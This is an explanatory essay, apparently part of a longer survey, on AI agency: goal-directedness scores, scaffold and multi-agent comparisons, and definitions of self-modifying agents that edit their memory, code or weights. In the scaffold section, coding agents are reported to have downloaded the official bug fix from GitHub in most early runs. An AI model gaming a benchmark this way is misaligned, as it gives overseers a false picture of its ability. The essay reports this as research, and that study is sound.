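A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure shows how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, regardless of whether the mouse likes cheese.

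The score does not measure capability, because its maximum grows with the number of decisions a system makes. Each decision can add evidence of a goal. A chess program that makes 40 moves with 30 options each can score at most 40 × ln 30, or about 136. A thermostat that makes 200 correct decisions to switch the heating on or off could score 200 × ln 2, or about 139. The thermostat would appear slightly more goal-directed than a perfect chess player, even though it is not more capable.

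The choice of variables matters here too. If we allow any goal, a system that always responds the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. It makes more sense to score a coding agent on whether the tests pass.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. With a second mouse, the calculations quickly become unmanageable, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do.

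Proponents of this view are right that no finite set of observations can pick out a single goal from every possible description. But researchers can often tell apart the descriptions that matter. For example, if they swap a piece of cheese for another and a mouse still goes to it, the mouse wasn't after that particular piece. Other people can also check how well a model fits the observations.

### What researchers have measured in language models

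Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from capability by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a command that measured their heights slightly inaccurately. It could measure each block any number of times. The researchers also tested how accurately the model estimated a single block's height when that was its only task, and simulated the tower it could build with that accuracy. If random choices give a 15-centimetre tower and full use of the model's abilities gives a 17-centimetre one, the possible gain is 2 centimetres. A model that builds a 16.5-centimetre tower achieves 1.5 of those 2 centimetres,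 so its score is 0.75.

None of the eight models appeared to be fully goal-directed on this task, in the sense of fully using the abilities they had, though the best came close. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger job. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not eliminate the difference. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower.

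However, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring carefully. The researchers also ran their tests in March and April 2025 without a scaffold, so the scores may not hold for agents built on these models.

A model may also pursue its goal sensibly but be wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, on navigating grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs.

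The researchers then trained a second network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's bad moves would have been good ones on that map. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the reconstruction was rough, and overall the model's moves fit the true grid somewhat better than they fit the reconstructed map. Altering the internal activity also did not reliably change the moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map to choose them.

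*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers gave a coding model lists of two to four steps to program and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) that together encode the next step. Using the output of these heads, the model could usually describe the step in words before it began writing the code. The researchers also recorded the heads' output before a step began in a Python program and copied it into a C++ program. The model then carried out at least part of the same step in C++ up to 96 per cent of the time.

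This is good evidence that talk of a model's goals can refer to something inside it. But Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task and compares it with the code so far, rather than holding on to the goal as it writes. If so, the goal persists partly because the task stays in the prompt, and in an agent the scaffold keeps it there. Researchers who study a model's internal workings therefore still have to decide whether to count the scaffold as part of the system.

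### Testable answers without a sharp line

Agency can depend on how a system is described and still be testable once the description is fixed. Speed is similar. A passenger sitting on a train is stationary relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both speeds can be measured. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a coding agent has the goal of repairing the shop. They could agree to count the scaffold, but not the user, as part of the system, and to treat the goal as real if the agent finds another route when its usual command stops working. They could then disable the command and see whether it does.

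Some frames are also better than others. A description of the agent that leaves out its tools is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to the shop's files. The best frame depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault may need to consider only the model, while an investigator asking who approved a harmful change will need to include the user.

A sharp line between agentic and non-agentic products is much harder to defend. Under MEG, agency is a matter of degree, and the yes-or-no result of the test by Kenton and colleagues can change with where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose one company sells a chatbot that suggests commands for the user to run, and another sells the same model with a scaffold that runs them automatically. Both systems may find and repair the same bugs if the user counts as part of the system, but otherwise only the second can repair anything. A buyer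 would learn more from knowing who runs the commands and who can stop them than from seeing the second product labelled "agentic".

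## Does turning a model into an agent make it more capable?

Turning a model into an agent can let it succeed at tasks where the bare model always fails, because some tasks need information or actions that a model can't supply by itself. But on one view, an agent usually does not do much better than the bare model, because most of what a system can do comes from the model inside it. Experiments that compare one good scaffold with another mostly support this view.

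### The general-capability view

The main evidence for this view is that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 of these scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to place every model and every benchmark on a single scale. Their formula is

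score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α (alpha) sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimate C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 79 per cent for GPT-5.

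The formula predicts scores well even though it has no term for the scaffold and many of the scores come from outside testers, who often used different scaffolds for different models. Its average R² is 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores (1 would be a perfect fit). Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and don't believe it captures everything a model can do. For example, the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair.

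Epoch AI has also measured how closely benchmarks agree on how models rank, using rank correlation. This is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Among 17 benchmarks (15 according to the notes on the analysis), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

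Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that account for the most variation among models. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its large weights are positive. The second is only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and some advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on this second component, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title.

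Epoch offers two readings of the first component. On the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. On the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities, which improve together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

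Correlations between benchmark scores can't settle which reading is right, because we would see them under either. Developers train models in many skills, and newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so scores for two skills can rise together even if neither skill helps the other. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will correlate highly for this reason alone. It counts the second component as weak evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training included.

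If the deep reading is right, a better model should be a better agent without special training, whereas if the contingent reading is right, developers have to train it for the work. Both readings concern differences between models, so neither covers what a scaffold adds. Researchers have to measure that by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

### One scaffold against another

Companies have put a lot of work into scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, checked whether these beat its own, simpler scaffolds. It compared time horizons, meaning how long a task can be, in human working time, for an AI to complete it at a given success rate. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions, other copies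 rate them, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated one.

Neither company's scaffold did significantly better. When METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. However, people mostly use these products interactively, and METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. The products might do better with a programmer who checks the work as it goes along.

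Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. They also reran the same combinations unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the result, from success to failure or the reverse, for 13 per cent of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13 per cent of results, and switching the model changed 26 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired between 36 and 38 of the 45 bugs whichever scaffold it used, while the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, repaired between 10 and 15.

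Scaffolds can differ much more in how many tokens they use than in how often they succeed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most of the differences could be due to chance. But one model used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the Goose scaffold and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many. Part of that difference may come from how each scaffold counts tokens.

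The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted solutions that looked plausible but were wrong. A user would need to check OpenHands's solutions more carefully, even though it solved about as many tasks as Goose.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the biggest differences in success. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that plan first, one of which also had a "rater" that reviewed progress. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 56 per cent of the time in ReAct and 84 per cent in the scaffold with the rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on that level was only 6 points.

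The 28-point gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the ReAct agent had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the loop. Second, Starace completed only 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, mostly because of a software fault that affected Anthropic's models. The 28-point figure leaves out the runs with that fault. If we count them as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The true gap could be in between, because leaving those runs out exaggerates it if the fault was more common on harder questions.

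The two planning scaffolds can be compared more fairly because they had the same tools. Opus 4.7 did better with both than with ReAct, by similar margins. But the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on only 22.6 per cent of the easier tasks when it had to write a full plan first, well below its results with the other two scaffolds. So the structure of the loop can matter a lot for a particular model.

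### Why the results differ

The coding studies may show small differences partly because an agent with a command line can already search, read and edit files and run tests, so a more elaborate scaffold adds little. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard bugs changed by at most one when they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line. GAIA tasks depend more on finding things on the web, so having a browser or search tool may matter more there.

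Starace also switched off the models' reasoning, the thinking they normally write out before they answer. A scaffold that makes the model plan might then supply planning the model would otherwise have done unprompted. Liu and Han found weak evidence of this in one model, which lost 11 points without reasoning in mini-SWE-agent but gained slightly in the other two scaffolds. With only 45 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

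Chance probably explains many published gaps in scores. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a true 5-point difference 80% of the time. On the larger test, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

Other gaps come from a bad match between a scaffold and a model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard bugs. A scaffold can also do badly because testers connected it poorly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

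The evidence supports no simple rule about whether scaffolds help weak or strong models more. *AgentSynth* (2025) offers some evidence that scaffolds matter less as models improve, because a planning scaffold roughly doubled the success of two weaker models on its easiest computer tasks. Starace predicted the same pattern, but the strongest Claude model gained the most on GAIA's harder level. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), three scaffolds performed similarly with Gemini 3 Pro on crashes in the Linux kernel.

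### An agent loop against a single answer

All these comparisons are between agents. Results vary much more when the comparison is between an agent and a model that gets one chance to answer. A model without tools can't change a patient's record or find out what a shop charges today, however capable it is.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, use this contrast to define an agentic task. In simplified notation, a task is agentic if

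(L − S) / L > δ

L is the best average score any system could get by interacting with its surroundings, S is the best any single answer could get, and δ (delta) is a threshold that depends on the task. If interaction could raise the average from 0.4 to 0.8, the left side would be 0.5. Kim and colleagues note that a task may stop being agentic as models improve, because a later model may be able to do it with a single answer.

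*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in three set-ups on 19 kinds of task. In the first, the model answered in a single call. In the second, it had the same prompt plus tools, and chose its own steps in a ReAct loop. In the third, it had the tools, but people fixed the order of the steps in advance. The table shows the average score (1 is perfect) on five of the tasks.

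| Task | Single answer | Agent loop | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with patient records (MedAgentBench) | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Serving a shop's customers (τ-bench retail) | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Applying an airline's rules (RuleArena) | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Answering questions about financial data (FinQA) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Answering questions about a small table (BBH Penguins) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
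| Average of all 19 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Running the model in an agent loop raised its success rate on patient records from zero to more than two-thirds, but halved its score on questions about financial data. Tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly. In principle, an agent should never do worse than a single answer, since it could ignore its tools and answer at once.

The loop's average advantage disappeared when Kumar and colleagues tuned the prompts for single answers by hand, which raised their average to 0.56, the same as the loop's. With the untuned prompts, single answers cost $0.44 per hundred tasks, compared with $1.66 for the loop. A better prompt can replace a tool on many tasks, though not on ones like the patient records.

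The set-up with fixed steps did best overall, although it gave the model the least freedom. This suggests that the tools and a good procedure helped more than letting the model decide what to do next. The comparison favours fixed steps somewhat, because people had spent weeks building their knowledge of each task into the procedure. A newer model might also choose its steps better than DeepSeek-V3.1 did.

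Letting a model choose its own steps helps more when nobody knows in advance what information it will need. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built a research assistant and tested it on 199 questions about scientific papers. The model alone answered 38.7 per cent correctly, compared with 87.4 per cent when it ran in a loop with tools for searching and reading papers. When the software searched once and gave the model a fixed set of passages, the model did worse than it did with no passages. So the model needed to be able to look again when the first passages didn't contain the answer.

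*LogDx-CI* (2026) shows a similar effect in diagnosing software failures. It compared 11 ways of preparing an error log for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model answered only once, scores ranged from 0.249 to 0.670. When it had up to five turns and four tools, all 11 scores fell between 0.690 and 0.749. The extra turns and tools helped most when the model started with poor information, and added only 0.077 to the best single-answer score.

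In software repair, the measured benefit of running a model in a loop depends heavily on the details of the comparison. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-nano repaired 31 of 100 bugs in a loop. It repaired none in a single answer, even when the prompt contained every file it needed. But the prompt was 64,000 tokens long, and many of the repairs failed because they gave wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. In a loop, the model would have seen an error message and could have tried again.

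A model can sometimes repair software without being an agent, if the code fits in its context window and the prompt is good. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the code in its context window, with no tools or agent loop. It repaired 38 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32 per cent for carefully tuned agent scaffolds.

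### What a model's own score predicts

If general capability explains most of what a system can do, the models that are best without tools should also be best with them. *JFinBench* (2026) tested 12 models on questions from Japanese financial exams, first without tools and then with a command line and web access. Every model improved, one by 29.9 points, but their ranking changed little. The rank correlation was 0.87, and the same three models led both times.

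The size of the improvement is harder to predict. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 without tools and gained 28.5 points from searching. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4 without tools but gained 49.4, which reduced the gap between the two models from 24 points to about 3. Someone who knew only the scores without tools would have badly underestimated DeepSeek as a search agent.

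Tools can also make a model perform worse. In *AgentHop* (2026), a test of tracing answers through scientific citations, 3 of 19 models did worse with seven tools than with none. Weaker models generally gained more from the tools than stronger ones. On 43 physics problems in *PHYRD* (2026), four models solved between two and nine more with tools. A fifth, GLM, solved one fewer, because it solved seven new problems but failed eight that it had solved without tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents working with images often used their tools just to confirm answers they could have reached without them.

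Forecasting how well an agent will perform therefore takes more than knowing that it is "agentic". A forecast would be much more accurate if the forecaster knew that the task requires access to patient records and that the agent has it. For a question about a small table, the label might even lead the forecaster to expect a higher score when the score will fall.

### Adding a capability or revealing it

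Defenders of the general-capability view can reply that scaffolds only bring out capability the model already had. Researchers call using prompting, tools and scaffolding in this way elicitation. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 33 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with more. The weights were the same, so on this view the model could do the harder repairs all along, but the first test didn't show it.

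We can write the idea in the symbols for a model θ and a scaffold Σ. If S(θ, Σ) is the success rate of the two together, the model's full capability is the best result it could get in any scaffold:

C(θ) = max S(θ, Σ), taken over all scaffolds Σ

The elicitation gap is the difference between C(θ) and the model's result in the scaffold someone tested. Nobody can try every scaffold, so a test gives only a lower bound on C(θ). If capability means C(θ), turning a model into an agent never adds capability, because C(θ) is a maximum that already includes every agent anyone could build from the model.

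That makes the reply true by definition, and it credits the model with the scaffold's work. A language model connected to a strong chess program would win at chess, but we would learn nothing about the model's own ability. Kumar and colleagues found real cases when they had software design procedures automatically. For three of their tasks, it wrote ordinary programs that needed no language model. Tools can also supply the answer directly. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair from GitHub in 71 per cent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

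Putting a weaker model in the same scaffold can show whether an agent's ability comes from the model or the scaffold. If the score hardly changes, most of the ability comes from the scaffold. In Liu and Han's offline tests, replacing Claude Opus 5.5 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reduced the number of hard bugs repaired from about 37 to about 12, so much of the ability there came from the model.

A buyer wants to know what the product will do, which depends on both the model and the scaffold. C(θ) is more useful to a safety tester, who wants to know what anyone could do with the model after its release. The tester should try several good scaffolds and all the tools a user might plausibly connect, because a low score with one poor scaffold is weak evidence that the model can't do something dangerous.

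### One agent against several

Some schemes put teams of agents a stage above single agents, as Sapkota and colleagues do. Kim and colleagues tested whether teams actually do better. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and the software joins their answers together.
- **Centralised.** A lead agent divides up the work and checks the results.
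- **Decentralised.** The agents discuss the task with one another as equals.
- **Hybrid.** A lead agent directs the others, who can also talk among themselves.

The single agent and the teams had the same tools and instructions, and the agents in a team shared roughly the same total number of steps as the single agent had. For each benchmark, the table compares the best and worst kinds of team with the single agent, averaged over the models. The changes are relative, so +80.8 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

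| Type of task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

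Over all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent. This average combines large gains and large losses, which seem to depend mainly on whether the work divides into parts. In financial analysis, one agent can study news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. In Minecraft, making a wall out of a stone called diorite takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and craft the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the agents used much of their budget on messages.

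Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The results in the table fit this only roughly. On each of the three benchmarks where the single agent scored below 45 per cent, at least one kind of team did better. Above 45 per cent, teams did worse on two benchmarks, but one kind of team did slightly better on the third, which tested office tasks. The threshold also can't explain why using teams reduced performance much more in Minecraft than in software repair, since single agents had similar success rates in both.

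The full statistical model, which also includes the number of tools and the overhead of coordination, correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20 per cent for random choice. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining only about 37 per cent of their variation. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are the least certain, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

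The equal budgets make this a good test of coordination, but companies may give a team a much larger budget than a single agent. A larger budget could help on tasks where several attempts are useful and someone can recognise the best one. It would help less with a task like crafting the wall, where a single agent needs only three steps and the other agents have nothing useful to do.

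## What counts as a system modifying itself

In the experiments on scaffolds, people chose the agent's prompts and tools. But an agent that can edit files can also edit its own scaffold, and one with access to its weights can change those too. Graffius treats this kind of change as a mark of the most advanced machines. Depending on the definition, though, self-modifying systems could include only a few research prototypes or nearly every chatbot.

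### Changes that last

Ren and colleagues, who describe an agent A as a model's weights θ together with a scaffold Σ, treat self-improvement as an update to one or both. In slightly simplified notation, the agent at step t produces its next version by the rule

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ, Sₜ)

Sₜ is a signal the agent generated by running, such as a record of what it tried, a criticism of its own work or a proposed edit. The operator U turns this signal into changes to θ or Σ, which must be durable but can be reversible. U can draw on earlier versions of the agent as well as the current one, so it can restore an old version if a change turns out badly.

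Changes to the temporary working state, X, don't count. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fails because it sent another program a date in the wrong format. If the agent only corrects the date and continues, only X has changed, and the agent may make the same mistake later. In the framework's design, a "reflector" identifies what went wrong and saves a written lesson, which the agent retrieves when it has a similar task. Saving the lesson changes the scaffold's memory, so the agent has modified itself.

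The signal also has to come from the agent's own activity. If a developer rewrites the prompt after reading a competitor's manual, Σ changes, but not because of anything the agent did. But the agent doesn't have to make the change itself. Ren and colleagues include cases where it only supplies material, such as its attempts at a set of problems, which a separate training program uses to adjust θ.

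The formula doesn't require the new version to be better. An agent that saves a false lesson has changed itself as durably as one that saves a true one. So although Ren and colleagues present U as an account of self-improvement, the formula defines self-modification, and it takes an experiment to find out whether a given change helped.

### What an agent can change

An agent can change its weights with or without the usual training methods. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and choose the training settings, and a standard training program then adjusted the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did without the training program. They gave a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 access to its own weights through a Python session and blocked the calculations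 that training relies on. In each session, the model could run up to 200 pieces of code and test itself up to 20 times. It examined how its answers had failed, wrote new values into the weights, and compared its results with and without the edit.

Each of the four parts of the scaffold can change as well. Several of these examples come from Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from their programming work:

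- Prompts: in 2024, Fernando and colleagues had language models optimise the prompts they run on.
- Memory: SWE-Exp turns its successful and failed software repairs into lessons, which it retrieves when it works on later bugs.
- Tools: Live-SWE-agent writes small programs in the middle of a repair and then uses them as tools.
- Control logic: Gödel Agent modifies its own implementation, and the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) edits the code that calls the model and supplies its tools.

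Changes to the scaffold are much more common in this research than changes to the weights. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues classify, 51 mainly change resources such as memory and tools, 43 mainly change how the software organises the work, and only 14 mainly change the model. This is probably because scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo. For example, a developer can read and delete a saved lesson, but can't easily find one lesson among billions of weights.

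### Who proposes a change and who approves it

Two systems can change the same component and still differ greatly in how much of the process they control. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a proposed version of an agent from the version the agent adopts, since something has to accept the proposal before it affects later work. So for any change we can ask what changes, and who or what proposes the change, judges it, and puts it into use.

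| Case | What changes | Who proposes it | Who judges it | Who puts it into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on text that people wrote | Weights | A training program that developers set up | Developers, with tests | Developers |
| A recommender that retrains every day | Weights | A training program, using what people watched | An automatic check, or nobody | A schedule that engineers set |
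| An agent that saves notes | Memory | The agent | Often nobody but the agent | The scaffold, which loads the notes next time |
| An agent that edits its own code | Control logic, and perhaps prompts and tools | The agent | Usually a set of test tasks | Software that runs the new version |
| The Qwen model of Fan and colleagues | Weights | The model | A test on reserved problems, then the model | The model, by submitting the edit |

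Training on text that people wrote falls outside the definition because the text doesn't come from the model's own activity. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which uses data from the model's own attempts at problems, and Ren and colleagues explicitly include such methods. So a chatbot whose weights never change in use may have gone through a lot of what they call self-improvement before its release, although people chose the problems, the scoring and the release date.

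The recommender is a less obvious case. People mostly watch the videos it shows them, so the data it learns from partly reflect its own earlier choices. Ren and colleagues restrict their definition to agents built on large general-purpose models, but by the same reasoning the recommender modifies itself every night. If engineers trained it only on viewing records from another website, it would not be modifying itself, even though the nightly procedure would look the same.

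An AI system can also edit a recommender's weights without modifying itself. In *Weight Coding* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the weights of a large recommender and evaluated more than 2,000 configurations of edits to them. Engineers chose which candidates to test on real users and which to ship. The work took skill, but it didn't change Opus's own weights.

The model of Fan and colleagues has the most control of the five, though still within limits. Once it had selected an edit, the surrounding software tested the edit once on practice problems hidden from the model, and the model then chose whether to submit it. In five of the first eight sessions it chose not to. Each session started from the original weights, so weight changes didn't accumulate between sessions. They do accumulate in the robot-like agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), which works by "day" and examines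 itself by "night", starting each night from the weights that the previous night left.

It is also somewhat unclear what "itself" means in these experiments. In Fan and colleagues' study, the model that does the editing keeps its original weights during a session, and the edit affects only the copy it runs for tests. In another task, the researchers put random values into a copy of the model, and the undamaged model repaired it. Calling this self-repair is reasonable if "the model" means everything that started from the same weights file, but if it means the particular copy that is running, one copy repaired another.

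### Simple and old systems that modify themselves

Self-modification is part of machine learning, the lowest category in the usual ranking, as well as the highest, because a program learns by changing what it will do in future. In 1947, in a passage that Fan and colleagues quote, Alan Turing said that letting a machine alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism for learning from experience.

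Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program changed how it played in response to its results. Ren and colleagues call it an advanced learning system, not a self-improving one, because its learning procedure stayed fixed. This standard is stricter than their own formula, which allows a fixed training program to adjust θ. If a language model improves itself by learning from its own attempts at maths problems, a checkers program that learns from its own games seems to do so too.

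EURISKO, Lenat's program from the early 1980s, could also change its methods. His earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to propose and evaluate mathematical concepts. EURISKO used them to propose and evaluate heuristics as well, so it could try to improve its own rules for finding promising ideas.

EURISKO proposed its own changes but relied on its user to judge them. Ren and colleagues trace this criticism to a 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote their survey. The program couldn't reliably work out for itself which rules deserved credit for a success. Even so, it was modifying itself decades before anyone built the language-model agents that Graffius ranks below self-modifying machines.

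Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 ranking reverses the usual order by putting plain self-modification at the lowest of three levels, as described in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The example is a polymorphic virus, a malicious program that alters its own code, typically to escape detection, without necessarily getting better at anything. The middle level contains systems that improve their performance by a fixed method, and the top level contains systems that improve their ability to improve. On this scale, self-modification alone is almost no evidence of what a program can do.

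### Where papers from 2026 draw the line

Zhang and colleagues put nearly all current language models and agents on Yampolskiy's middle level, weak recursive self-improvement, because these systems rely on machine learning to get better at tasks. They also count a model that adapts to the text it is given while it answers. Ren and colleagues exclude this kind of adaptation because only X changes. Zhang and colleagues' category includes nearly every product on the market, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

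*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for self-modification. Some measure of success has to guide the changes, the changes have to last beyond the session, and the agent has to decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that automatically stores every conversation fails the first condition, because no measure of success guides what it stores. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from people's judgements of its answers, fails the third.

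Zhou and colleagues allow human approval but also require the agent to do better after the change than before, under comparable conditions. The change has to affect the agent and not just the program it is working on, it has to come from the agent's experience of coding, and the agent has to use it again. A note that the agent never reads again, or reads and ignores, doesn't count.

| Case | Ren and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues (coding agents only) | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
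|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a draft within one conversation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Storing every conversation automatically | Yes, by the formula | Only if later work improves | No | Yes |
| Saving selected lessons from failures | Yes | Only if later work improves | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the model's own answers, with people judging them | Yes | Only if later work improves | No | Yes |

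The papers also disagree about how long a change has to last to count as self-modification. Suppose an agent writes a small search tool in the fifth step of a repair, uses it in the thirtieth, and deletes it when the repair is finished. Zhou and colleagues accept reuse within a single task, so the tool could count. Lin and colleagues would exclude it because it didn't outlast the session.

These differences partly reflect the papers' purposes. Lin and colleagues study security, so they care most about whether a harmful change could persist without anyone approving it. Zhou and colleagues want to know whether agents learn from experience, so they ask for evidence of a benefit. Both choices are sensible, but they give very different counts of self-modifying systems. Under Lin and colleagues' conditions, a company can also take an agent out of the category without changing its abilities, by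 adding a button that a person must press before each change.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

Self-improvement requires a standard of what is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it as a system helping to produce a version of itself or its outputs that some evaluator judges to be better. The evaluator might be a set of software tests, another model or a person. Because outputs count, a chatbot that corrects its own draft improves itself by this definition, even though it doesn't modify itself.

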